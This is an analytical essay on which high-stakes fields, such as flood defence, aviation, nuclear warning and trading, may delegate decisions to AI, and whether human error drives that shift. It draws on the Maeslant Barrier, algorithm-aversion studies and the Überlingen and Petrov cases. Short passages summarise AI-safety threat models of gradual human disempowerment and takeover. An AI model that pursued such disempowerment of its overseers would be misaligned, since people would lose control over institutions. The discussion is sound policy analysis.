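# Which high-stakes fields are likely to hand decisions to AI first, and how far human error would drive it

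## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Computers have informed emergency decisions for decades. They forecast storms, flag suspicious network traffic, estimate how fast a disease is spreading and project inflation, and usually a person then decides what to do. Some people expect institutions to hand more of these decisions to AI as it improves, and to do so soonest where human judgement has failed with serious consequences, in fields such as cyber defence, disaster management, pandemic response and economic policy. That expectation combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that these fields will hand over decisions before others do, and the second is that human error will drive the change, when speed and cost might have driven it anyway.

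At least one government has already handed such a decision to a machine. A computer decides when to close the Maeslant Barrier, a pair of gates, each 210 metres wide, that can shut the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea. CGI, the company that built the software, reports that the Dutch ministry in charge chose a computer in the 1990s because it considered human error a greater risk than computer error. The barrier's designers could tolerate at most one wrong decision to stay open in 100,000, while people, CGI claims, fail about once in 1,000 decisions. CGI gives no source for its figure about people and has a product to sell, so the figure deserves little weight.

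### The parts of a decision

The word "decision" covers several jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four kinds of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. An authority facing a threat, for example, has to gather information, predict what will happen, choose a response and carry it out. Each kind of work can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and a single system can automate each to a different degree.

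The storm of 21 December 2023 triggered two such arrangements in the Netherlands. The Maeslant software collects readings from weather stations and buoys and recalculates the expected water level every ten minutes. The gates close when the forecast passes 3 metres above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam, or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, according to *Maeslant Barrier* by Rijkswaterstaat, the national agency for public works and water. In Delfzijl, on the north coast, the local water authority, Noorderzijlvest, announced that it would shut the openings where roads pass through the dyke. Its notice, *Closure of dyke passages at 14:00 due to high water*, gives hardly any reasoning beyond the rule that the authority always closes them when the forecast reaches 3 metres. Under its protocol, work starts three hours ahead.

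At the barrier, a machine did all four parts of the job. In Delfzijl, a forecast and a written rule left people with only the closing to do. The opposite split is just as possible. A mayor could decide on a hunch, and an automatic system could then alert every phone in town.

Handing over a decision most naturally means handing over the choice itself, but handing over another part, such as the forecast, can have much the same effect. If a rule requires closing at 3 metres, whoever produces the forecast in effect makes the choice, because the difference between 2.9 and 3.1 automatically changes the outcome. An official who insists on making the final choice but takes a model's forecast on faith therefore has less control over the decision than the job title suggests.

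### Four levels of authority

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces engineers' practice of grading automation back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles. Four levels are enough for most public decisions, and examples from an imaginary river town can illustrate all four.

At the lowest level, the system advises. It forecasts a 60% chance that the river will top the levee by dawn and may recommend clearing the east bank, and the duty official decides whether to order an evacuation. At the second level, the system acts only once a person approves. It drafts a street-by-street evacuation order, which goes out when the official sends it. At the third level, it acts unless a person vetoes, so the order goes out at ten o'clock if nobody has stopped it by then. At the highest level, it acts alone and reports afterwards,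 so the official learns of the evacuation when the residents do.

The move from approval to veto is probably the largest of the three, because an order now goes out unless the official stops it. Suppose the official is asleep or busy with forty other calls on one night in five. Under approval, even a perfect forecast leaves a fifth of real floods without an order, and these are misses. Under veto, the floods all get their order, but a fifth of the system's mistaken orders also go out without anyone having looked at them, and these are false alarms. An institution choosing between the two levels is therefore choosing which mistake it would rather make when no one is paying attention. Even when someone is awake, a veto may not be a real check. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, points out that reviewers need information, competence, time and a practical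 ability to refuse.

Real systems blur these levels. The Maeslant Barrier needs no human intervention in principle, but a team from Rijkswaterstaat watches every expected flood and can step in. Rijkswaterstaat's *Stormvloedrapport 101 van 21 en 22 december 2023* records the closure in that storm as the first automatic one at the normal closing level since the barrier was completed in 1997. Until then, according to Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, the gates had closed only for tests or because the operators intervened. The computer therefore had the authority to close the barrier for 26 years before it first used that authority in a real storm. Its track record is very short for its age, as it would be for any machine that acts only in rare emergencies.

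*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI systems by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver down to observer. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a system that improves gains autonomy only if someone decides to grant it. A very capable system can be required to consult its user before every step, while a weak one can run unattended on a simple task.

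### Support, delegation and deference

In *decision support*, a system informs or recommends, but a person formally decides. *Delegation* means formally authorizing a system to decide or act within stated limits. *Deference* means following a system's output without independently checking it, whoever holds the formal authority. In the river town, the advisory and approval levels are decision support as far as the choice is concerned, and the veto and acting-alone levels are delegation. Deference can occur at any level where a person still has a say.

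A product's name is a poor guide to whether it makes decisions or only supports them. The Maeslant computer controls the barrier itself, yet Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans translate its Dutch initials, BOS, as "Decision & Support System". Elsewhere, a tool with "assistant" in its name may be making every decision.

Economists explained why this happens well before AI advisers were common. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects. The superior has probability *E* of learning what the projects are worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. The superior picks the project she prefers if she is informed. If only the subordinate is informed, she rationally accepts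 the subordinate's proposal, because some projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. The subordinate therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose the superior is a flood official who has time to study the evidence on one night in ten, and the subordinate is a system that has an answer on nine nights in ten. The official signs every order but actually decides only 10% of cases. The system decides 81%. In the other 9%, neither has an answer and nothing happens.

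Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and a crisis brings both. Their subordinate is a person with career interests, so the harm from rubber-stamping his proposals depends on how far his interests diverge from his superior's. A flood model has no career interests, but it can still be wrong in a consistent direction, and an official who signs without looking faces much the same problem. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, applies this directly to AI and argues that a system that supplies the list of options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off.

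This is why an adviser can hold more power than an automatic system. The Maeslant computer has formal authority over one pair of gates, on one published condition, with a team standing by. Suppose an evacuation adviser has no formal authority, but officials have accepted its last two hundred recommendations on which districts to clear, when, and by which roads. A change in its output would move a hundred thousand people rather than a pair of gates, yet no statute mentions or limits its power.

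The officials may have checked all two hundred recommendations and agreed with each one, so their acceptances do not prove deference. Deference is clear when people follow the machine even though other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Deference is not always a mistake. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that people should defer by default except in four situations: the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably did not take into account. The last applies to an official who has just heard by radio that a bridge upstream is jammed with debris. Lange rejects the stronger view that users should replace their own reasons with the verdict of any system that reliably beats them.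 The best case for that view, as he presents it, is that mixing in their own opinions will on average make the answer worse. He objects that opaque systems give few signs of when they are failing, and that a good record tempts users to assume the machine has already accounted for whatever they know. His rule is sensible, but recognizing the exceptions takes attention that an overloaded official lacks.

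Trusting a machine is different from handing it a decision. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) observes that employees may have to follow a system they distrust. They may also trust its advice while denying that it has any right to direct them.

### Rival definitions of delegation

Writers on AI use "delegation" to mean either a formal grant of authority or a habit of relying on AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines it as a sequence of decisions about who does a task, together with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, clear roles and boundaries, and some way of establishing trust. The three Google DeepMind researchers are designing rules for AI systems that pass work to one another and to people, so they need to know who is responsible to whom, and for what. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz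 de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines the term by what users do. Delegation in this sense occurs when someone adopts an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with limited checking, limited comparison with alternatives or reduced deliberation.

These definitions classify the two flood cases in opposite ways. The official who signs every order unread has transferred nothing in the DeepMind sense but has delegated completely in the behavioural sense. The Maeslant Barrier is a clear transfer of authority, but it fits the behavioural definition badly because people argued over its rule at length before the first storm and no user is adopting a recommendation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe deference in the terms above, which is harder to trace than a formal grant of authority because it leaves few documents. They concede that most existing studies measure intentions or self-reported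 use, with little direct observation of people relying on AI for consequential decisions. They suggest checking how often users adopt a recommendation that conflicts with their own earlier view or with an expert's.

Delegation can also be defined as a matter of degree. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) defines it as the weight an organisation gives the AI's recommendation relative to that of an independently validated process. If the AI recommends 400 buses, the validated process recommends 200 and the AI's weight is a quarter, the organisation sends 250. This definition works for quantities such as the number of buses, but less well for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to order an evacuation.

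### Rules, statistical models and language models

"AI" also covers very different kinds of machinery. A fixed rule sets a response to a condition that people chose in advance, such as the 3-metre line in Delfzijl. Anyone can read the rule before the storm and know what it will do, but it fails in situations its writers did not foresee. A statistical model estimates a quantity or a probability from past data. People can check its estimates against what later happened if there are enough outcomes to compare, but someone must still decide how high a probability justifies acting. Many automatic systems combine a forecast with a rule, as the Maeslant Barrier does.

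Language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and produce text in reply, do more of the deciding than systems that only make predictions. Park argues that a prediction is an input to someone's judgement, whereas a language model proposes an action and gives reasons for it, so its support starts to work as "delegated judgement". An AI agent also carries out the decision. Feng and colleagues define an agent as a software system, containing one or more AI models, that takes actions within some environment.

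An institution can quickly rewrite its own 3-metre rule, but it has less room to change a commercial language model. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment, the training by which developers steer a model towards values such as safety and honesty. He also tested commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using scenarios that included 20 choices between two options. After alignment, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it legitimate reason to, and the commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Park also calculated how much harder a model is to shift when its preference is stronger, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. A model that favours an option 90% of the time must move 0.51 units to become evenly split, while one that favours it 99% of the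 time must move 1.61, about three times as far. The scenarios were management dilemmas, and Park does not consider organisations that run and align their own models. Still, a ministry that buys a model from a vendor for advice also takes on some of the vendor's priorities.

Most automated systems that make high-stakes decisions today are rules or statistical models. Their history is good evidence about when institutions hand decisions to machines, but weaker evidence about how well a language model would make them.

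### High stakes, and why the field is the wrong unit

A decision is high-stakes when an error does severe harm and is hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues call these properties criticality and reversibility, and they treat both separately from complexity. The distinction is useful because a simple decision can have severe consequences. The decision to close the Maeslant barrier depends on a forecast at two places, yet a needless closure costs shipping millions of euros, according to CGI, and a missed one could flood the area behind the gates. They also list verifiability, meaning how hard it is to check the result. The barrier decision is easy to check because the water level is on record by morning, whereas people may argue for years over whether an evacuation that proved unnecessary was a mistake.

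These properties vary more within a field than its name suggests. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes authority in research teams as attached to particular actions: an actor may be allowed to propose something but not to execute, approve or stop it, and routine, reversible actions can be handed to a machine far more freely than costly or irreversible ones. A company might let software disconnect one infected laptop but never shut down the whole network. A central bank can rely on a model's inflation forecast for years while a committee still votes on interest rates. Flood defence alone includes a gate that a computer closes, a road closed under a written rule, and an evacuation order. Disaster management handed the gate decision to a computer in 1997, but it has barely begun to hand over the others.

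## The argument from human error, premise by premise

By CGI's account, the Dutch ministry put a computer in charge of the Maeslant Barrier because it expected people to make more mistakes. Anyone who expects other institutions to reason the same way about AI has to accept four premises:

1. People make costly errors in these decisions.
2. AI would make fewer errors, or cheaper ones.
3. Institutions can tell that it would.
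4. Institutions act on what they can tell.

The argument needs all four premises. A ministry could mismanage an evacuation, have a better system available and still change nothing, because nobody can show that the system is better or because the officials in charge don't want it.

### How AI-safety writers put it

Writers on AI safety usually rest the claim on competition. Ajeya Cotra, who researches the risks of advanced AI, uses the phrase "obsolescence regime" for a world in which refusing to rely on AI becomes uncompetitive. There, a company whose managers insist on their own judgement loses customers to one whose managers follow the AI, and an army whose commanders do the same loses battles. This can happen even if the managers are as good at their jobs as before, because their rivals have something better. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Cotra and Piper argue that the most important thing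 people can do is to stop before training a model "powerful enough to obsolete humans entirely".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route to a similar outcome. It argues that as AI gradually replaces human labour and thinking, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, because voting and consumer choice stop working as controls. David Duvenaud, a co-author, has made the same case in a newspaper. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?* describes the danger he sees as subtler and more immediate than the rogue takeovers that AI laboratories are racing to prevent.

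Competition puts much more pressure on a company than on a flood authority. Noorderzijlvest won't lose its dykes to a rival if it closes a road too late, and a central bank keeps its monopoly after a bad forecast. Public bodies can therefore put off relying on AI for a long time after it becomes the better choice, unless an enemy or a tight budget forces them to change. Most of them will need a reason other than competition, and the obvious one is a record of damaging mistakes.

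### Six kinds of human failure

The easiest premise to accept is that people make serious errors, but it isn't much use until we know what went wrong. At least six different things can go wrong, and a machine helps with some much more than others. We can use the imaginary river town for an example of each.

| Failure | In the river town | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | The official expects the levee to hold, and it breaks | Better prediction |
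| Delay | The forecast is right, but the order goes out after the road has flooded | Speed |
| Inconsistency between judges | Two officials see the same forecast and make opposite choices | A fixed procedure, even a crude one |
| Failure to act on known information | Engineers reported a weak stretch of levee two years ago, and nobody repaired it | Someone, or something, with the power to act |
| Self-interest | The mayor holds back the order because a needless evacuation would cost him votes | Taking the choice away from him |
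| Disagreement over values | Residents dispute how much disruption a small risk justifies | A legitimate way of settling the dispute |

AI most obviously offers better prediction and speed, which directly remedy only the first two failures. Each can partly substitute for the other, since an earlier forecast gives slow officials more time.

Any procedure that always gives the same answer to the same facts removes inconsistency, and the written rule in Delfzijl does this without a computer. But a consistent rule can still be inaccurate, because a wrong threshold will produce the same kind of error every time. A language model may not even be consistent, because its answer can change with the wording of the question.

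Engineers had already warned the town about the weak levee, so a machine that repeated their warning would only add to the unread reports. To help, it would need the power to order the repair. Taking the evacuation decision away from the mayor would stop him from delaying it for his own benefit. But he and his colleagues would probably decide whether to give it up, and they might choose a system or a setting that suits them.

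Disagreement over values is often not an error, although the losing side tends to call it one. A good forecast sometimes settles what looks like a dispute over values, because the two sides were only assuming different odds. If they still disagree after accepting the same odds, a machine can choose only by giving some people's priorities more weight than others'.

Real disasters usually combine several of these failures, so someone who cites a disaster as a reason to use AI should say which failure caused the damage. A better forecast would not have saved a town that ignored its engineers.

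### Would a machine do better?

The best evidence that handing decisions to AI would reduce errors comes from psychology. Since the 1950s, researchers have compared two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, an expert judges the facts, while in the statistical method, a formula combines them using fixed weights. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed 20 such studies, on subjects that included academic performance and parole violations. According to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), Meehl found that the algorithms outperformed the people.

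Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health or behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judges on average. They did clearly better in 63 of the studies, roughly as well in 65 and clearly worse in eight. A meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental-health practitioners, led by Aegisdottir (2006), also found that statistical methods were modestly more accurate.

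A 10% advantage is useful but modest, and nearly half of the studies in the larger review were close to ties. Even a tie favours the formula in practice, because a formula is cheaper than an expert. Many of the winning formulas were very simple, which suggests that much of their success came from applying the same weights every time, whereas a clinician might weigh the same symptom differently from one day to the next.

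Medical diagnosis is a partial exception. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded, from a limited set of studies, that diagnostic formulas were rarely better than doctors' judgement. Usually, one method missed fewer cases of disease and the other correctly cleared more healthy people. The formula did not do better on both counts in any comparison.

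That trade-off is why the premise has to be worded as "fewer or cheaper" errors. Suppose that over a period with ten real floods, the river town's officials miss two and order five needless evacuations, while a new system misses three and orders no needless ones. The system makes three errors to the officials' seven, but it leaves the town worse off if a missed flood costs twenty times as much as a needless evacuation. Counting each needless evacuation as one unit, the officials' errors cost 45 units and the system's cost 60.

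Crises are rare, which is the larger difficulty. A parole board sees thousands of prisoners, and within a few years it knows which of those it released reoffended. Researchers can fit a formula to half the cases and test it on the rest. A flood agency may see two great floods in a generation, and the second may come after engineers have rebuilt the levees and the town has doubled in size.

Showing that a system rarely fails takes many decisions. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 decisions, which is CGI's unsourced figure for people, a ministry would need to watch about 3,000 decisions without seeing a failure. A system that failed once in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of getting through that many without one. The Maeslant computer took 26 years to make its first automatic closure in a storm, and at that rate the test would last 78,000 years.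 Engineers therefore sensibly test the parts and simulate storms, but a simulation covers only the failures that somebody thought to include.

People have no advantage with rare events either. The duty official has seen no more great floods than the model's data include, and probably remembers them less exactly. People can sometimes add a fact that the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does every week, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. But people who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions, and these often make the predictions worse.

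### Could an institution tell?

Even if a system would make better decisions, an institution still has to find that out. An inquiry into something that went wrong usually prompts it to look, but inquiries are a poor way to compare people with machines.

One reason is hindsight. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. He gave readers an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war, told some of them the result, and asked what odds they would have given without knowing it. Readers gave higher odds to whichever result they had heard. After a flood, the warning signs look clearer than they were, so the official who missed them looks worse. A vendor who later runs the same data through a new model can easily make the model look good, particularly if its designers knew which flood it was meant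 to predict.

Inquiries also examine a biased sample of decisions. A missed flood leads to a public investigation, but there is almost no record of the nights when an official correctly ignored a doubtful forecast. Counting only the disasters overstates how often people fail, and it doesn't show how often a machine would have raised a false alarm on nights without a flood.

The other reason is that nobody sees what would have happened if the institution had chosen differently. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that an employer never learns how the rejected candidates would have performed. They add that forecasts about finance, politics and the environment often can't be checked for years.

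An agency can partly solve this problem for predictions by running the system silently alongside its staff, recording what it predicts, and comparing both sets of forecasts with the water level in the morning. This works because the forecast doesn't affect how high the river rises. It doesn't work for the choice of action. If the town evacuates at ten and everyone survives, the agency can't tell from the record whether leaving at midnight would have been just as safe and far less disruptive. Someone has to estimate that with another model, and the dispute is then about whether that model is right.

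Institutions sometimes misjudge an AI tool even where cases are plentiful and outcomes are clear. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recounts that the tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what a doctor had already worked out. Hospitals found the fault because they treat sepsis constantly, but a similar fault in a system for once-in-a-generation floods could go unnoticed until such a flood happened.

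### Do people follow the better forecaster?

In five studies with 2,367 participants, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people ignore good evidence. In the first study, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions, with the true answer shown after each one. Others made 15 predictions themselves, a third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or on their own.

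The model was much better. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the students' true results, where 1 would be perfect, and the participants' had a correlation of 0.16. In a different task, which involved ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice the size of the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who hadn't. Across the five studies, 741 people watched both forecasters, and 83% of them saw the model win. They were still among the least likely to bet on it. (In one of the four studies that allowed the comparison, the effect among people who had seen the model win was small enough to be chance.)

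This is algorithm aversion, and a loss of confidence seems to explain a good part of it. In all four of those studies, people lost confidence in the model after watching it make mistakes, but in only one did they lose confidence in a person after watching that person make larger mistakes. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be strongest among people whose forecasts the algorithm threatens to replace. In a public agency, those people often help decide whether to buy the algorithm.

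Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency, which they call algorithm appreciation. They measured it with a quantity called weight on advice, the share of the distance towards the advice that someone moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds. On average, participants who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. People also relied more on advice they believed was algorithmic when predicting the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. When 119 researchers were asked to guess the result for romantic attraction, they predicted on average that people would rely more on advice from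 other people.

The two sets of results are more compatible than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants generally had no objection to the model until they saw it make a mistake, which Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm do. Logg's team also reran the airline task without showing anyone past performance. In that version, 88% of participants chose the model over another person's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own.

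An emergency agency that installs a new system will probably be fairly willing to take its advice at first, as Logg's participants were, and may turn against it after its first public mistake. If crises are rare, the agency could trust the system for years because nothing has tested it.

Two further findings suggest that high-stakes institutions will be harder to persuade than the average participant. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 American national-security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals largely disregarded advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, they ended up less accurate than the amateurs. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), summarizing earlier research, also describes aversion to algorithms as often stronger among experts. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in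 decision-making situations with varying gravity*, found that aversion became more frequent as a decision's consequences became more serious. If that holds outside the laboratory, it is evidence against the idea that high-stakes fields will hand over decisions first.

Time pressure had the opposite effect in a replication of Dietvorst's design with 1,840 online participants. People who had to forecast quickly avoided the algorithm less, perhaps because they had less confidence in themselves. A crisis combines serious consequences with time pressure, and these experiments don't show which would have the stronger effect.

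Larger reviews confirm that neither aversion to AI nor preference for it is universal. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual, but the effect was small, averaging 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from two decades of consumer research and found an average aversion of 0.21, which they argue is changing quickly and partly reflects how researchers have studied it. By the first review's reasoning, people should readily accept a flood forecast from a machine but be much more reluctant to accept its order to leave a particular house with a bedridden parent inside.

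People are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly, as Dietvorst's team found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms partly because they believe algorithms, unlike people, can't learn from their mistakes, and that evidence of learning reduced this aversion. An institution that wants its staff to accept a system may therefore let them make small adjustments, though these tend to make the forecasts worse.

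Almost all of this research concerns individuals making low-stakes choices for a few dollars. Institutions, however, can order their members to follow the machine, as international aviation did.

### Überlingen: a collision that changed the rule

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were flying at the same height on crossing courses over southern Germany. The Swiss controller handling both was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. He noticed the danger less than a minute before the planes would meet, and told the Tupolev to descend.

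Both planes carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. When two aircraft converge, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Seconds after the controller spoke, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his order. Both planes descended and collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board, many of them schoolchildren.

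The official guidance had not made clear whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The German investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says, and in 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body that sets flight standards, changed its procedures accordingly. Pilots may still refuse a TCAS instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft. They also still fly the manoeuvre themselves, so by the four levels of authority TCAS only advises, but in practice the rule has moved the choice of manoeuvre to TCAS.

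All four premises held in this case. The controller had made a serious error, mostly through delay. TCAS was better placed to decide because it worked within seconds and coordinated both planes, while the controller knew nothing of its instructions. The evidence was unusually good. Flight recorders had preserved both paths, so investigators could work out that the planes would have missed each other if the Tupolev had climbed. A flood inquiry lacks that kind of counterfactual. A single international body could also change the rule for everyone. It helped that nobody disagreed about values, since every party wanted the planes to miss, and that a false alarm from TCAS usually causes no more than a brief, unnecessary climb.

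Even so, ICAO gave TCAS priority over controllers only after the Überlingen collision had killed 71 people, although the case for doing so had been nearly as strong the year before. In January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. The evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people. Japan called for action, but ICAO had not changed the rule by the time the planes collided over Germany. ICAO had failed to act on known information, and no improvement to TCAS would have fixed that.

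### Petrov: a warning that deserved distrust

Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, faced the opposite problem on 26 September 1983. He was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the computers of a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. His job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors. He reported that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile launches.

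Petrov had reasons that the computers had not taken into account. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. Lange's exceptions to deference cover this situation almost exactly. Under a rule like the one for TCAS, where the operator must follow the machine whatever else he knows, Petrov would have had to report an attack.

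Because nuclear attacks are so rare, he also had reason to doubt any single alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and that the system would detect 99% of attacks but raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Over 100 million nights, there would be about 1,000 attacks, 990 of them detected, and about 100,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms would be genuine, even though the system would be right on 99.9% of nights.

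One good decision is weak evidence for human judgement in general. Petrov said decades later that he had never been sure and that the odds had been about even, and another officer might have reported the launch as real. His case does show that a machine's speed can be of little use when it is best to wait for a second source. The Soviet command also could never have checked its satellites as thoroughly as the aviation industry checked TCAS, because planes come close to each other often enough to provide a record, but there had never been a missile attack for the satellites to detect.

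## Why some fields delegate sooner than others

Several conditions make an institution likely to hand over a decision early, and most of them have little to do with human error. One is the chance to test the machine, which doesn't depend on how well the institution's staff do their jobs. Aviation had that chance, but the Soviet command didn't.

### Six conditions for early delegation

The simplest reason a field delegates early is that people have too little time to act. When a threat does its damage in seconds and an operator needs a minute to understand it, the institution can only choose between a machine's decision and no decision, even if it finds a better operator.

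Frequent feedback helps an institution find out whether a system works. A firm that makes the same kind of decision ten thousand times a day, and learns by evening which were wrong, can compare a machine with its staff within a week. The trial is less risky if the firm can undo the machine's mistakes. Feedback and reversibility often go together, but not always. A doctor can easily reverse a change of diet but may not learn for years whether it did any good. An air-defence crew may learn within minutes that it has shot down the wrong aircraft, but it cannot undo the mistake.

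Fields delegate sooner when people agree on the objective, because that gives the machine a definite goal. Everyone wanted the two planes over Überlingen to miss each other, for example. Competition also speeds delegation by penalising institutions that hold back. Finally, someone has to be able to accept liability. A bank can compensate a customer when its software approves a wrong payment, but if software chooses which streets to evacuate and people die, the official who relied on it can't compensate them and may not know whether she, her agency or the vendor would be liable in court.

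A field could meet all six conditions or none, regardless of how competent its staff are. Human error matters mainly where feedback is frequent, because regular results reveal both people's mistakes and a machine's.

A high-stakes field may delegate early even though its errors can be hard to undo, because a decision can go wrong in two directions and often only one of them is irreversible. A company can reconnect a laptop that it cut off by mistake, but it can't take back the files that an intruder has copied. High stakes are a reason to use a machine when the disaster would come from failing to act and the action itself would do little harm, but they are a reason for caution if the action could also kill people.

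### When acting beats waiting

Some arithmetic makes this more exact. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if the threat isn't real, so it costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average. Waiting is a mistake only if the threat is real, so it costs *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore cheaper when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

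which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. This simple version assumes that acting in time prevents all the damage and that a justified response has no downside of its own.

Suppose that wrongly isolating an office computer costs $500 in lost work and a missed intrusion costs $100,000. The threshold is 500 / 100,500, or about 0.5%. The firm should therefore isolate a computer even when there is a 99% chance that nothing is wrong with it. Over a hundred such alarms, it would lose $49,500 to needless isolations and avoid a $100,000 loss.

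The firm could also ask an analyst first. Suppose the analyst is always right, costs $50 per alarm and takes half an hour to reply. A real intrusion does damage *D* during that half hour, so asking costs $50 + *p* × *D* on average, where *p* is the probability that the intrusion is real. Asking makes sense only if it costs less than either isolating the computer at once or ignoring the alarm. The table gives the cheapest response for each value of *p*.

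| Damage during the half-hour wait | Ignore the alarm | Ask the analyst | Isolate at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Below 0.05% | 0.05% to 30% | Above 30% |
| $20,000 | Below 0.06% | 0.06% to 2.2% | Above 2.2% |
| $90,000 | Below 0.5% | Never | Above 0.5% |

The firm should consult the analyst about a wide range of alarms if the intruder is slow, but never if the intruder is very fast, even though she makes no mistakes. An institution can therefore have a good reason to take people out of a decision even if their judgement is perfect. This means that automation in a fast-moving field is not, on its own, evidence that human error was the cause.

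### When people dispute the costs

People often disagree about the values of *F* and *M* in the formula. Suppose forecasters give the river town a 30% chance of flooding. Parents of small children consider a missed flood nine times as bad as a needless evacuation, which puts their threshold at 10%, so they want to leave. Shopkeepers who lost a week's trade to the last false alarm consider it only one and a half times as bad. Their threshold is 40%, so they want to stay.

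Both groups accept the forecast and apply the formula correctly, so further calculation can't settle the dispute. An automatic system still needs a threshold. If engineers set it to order evacuations at 20%, they have treated a missed flood as four times as bad as a needless evacuation, whether or not they considered that ratio.

Officials who decide case by case can leave that ratio unstated. Before they can delegate the decision, someone has to set the ratio where journalists and lawyers may find it, and politicians often have good reason to avoid that. Disputes over the ratio therefore tend to delay formal delegation, though officials can still quietly defer to a system whose ratio a vendor chose.

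### Trading: nearly every condition at once

Electronic trading meets nearly all the conditions. Prices can change within thousandths of a second, and a firm sees its profits and losses throughout the day. If its software buys something by mistake, the firm can usually sell it at a small loss. Everyone inside the firm agrees that the aim is to make money, rivals profit when the firm reacts late, and the firm bears its own losses. Software now executes most trades on the large exchanges. Speed and cost explain this well enough without considering human traders' mistakes.

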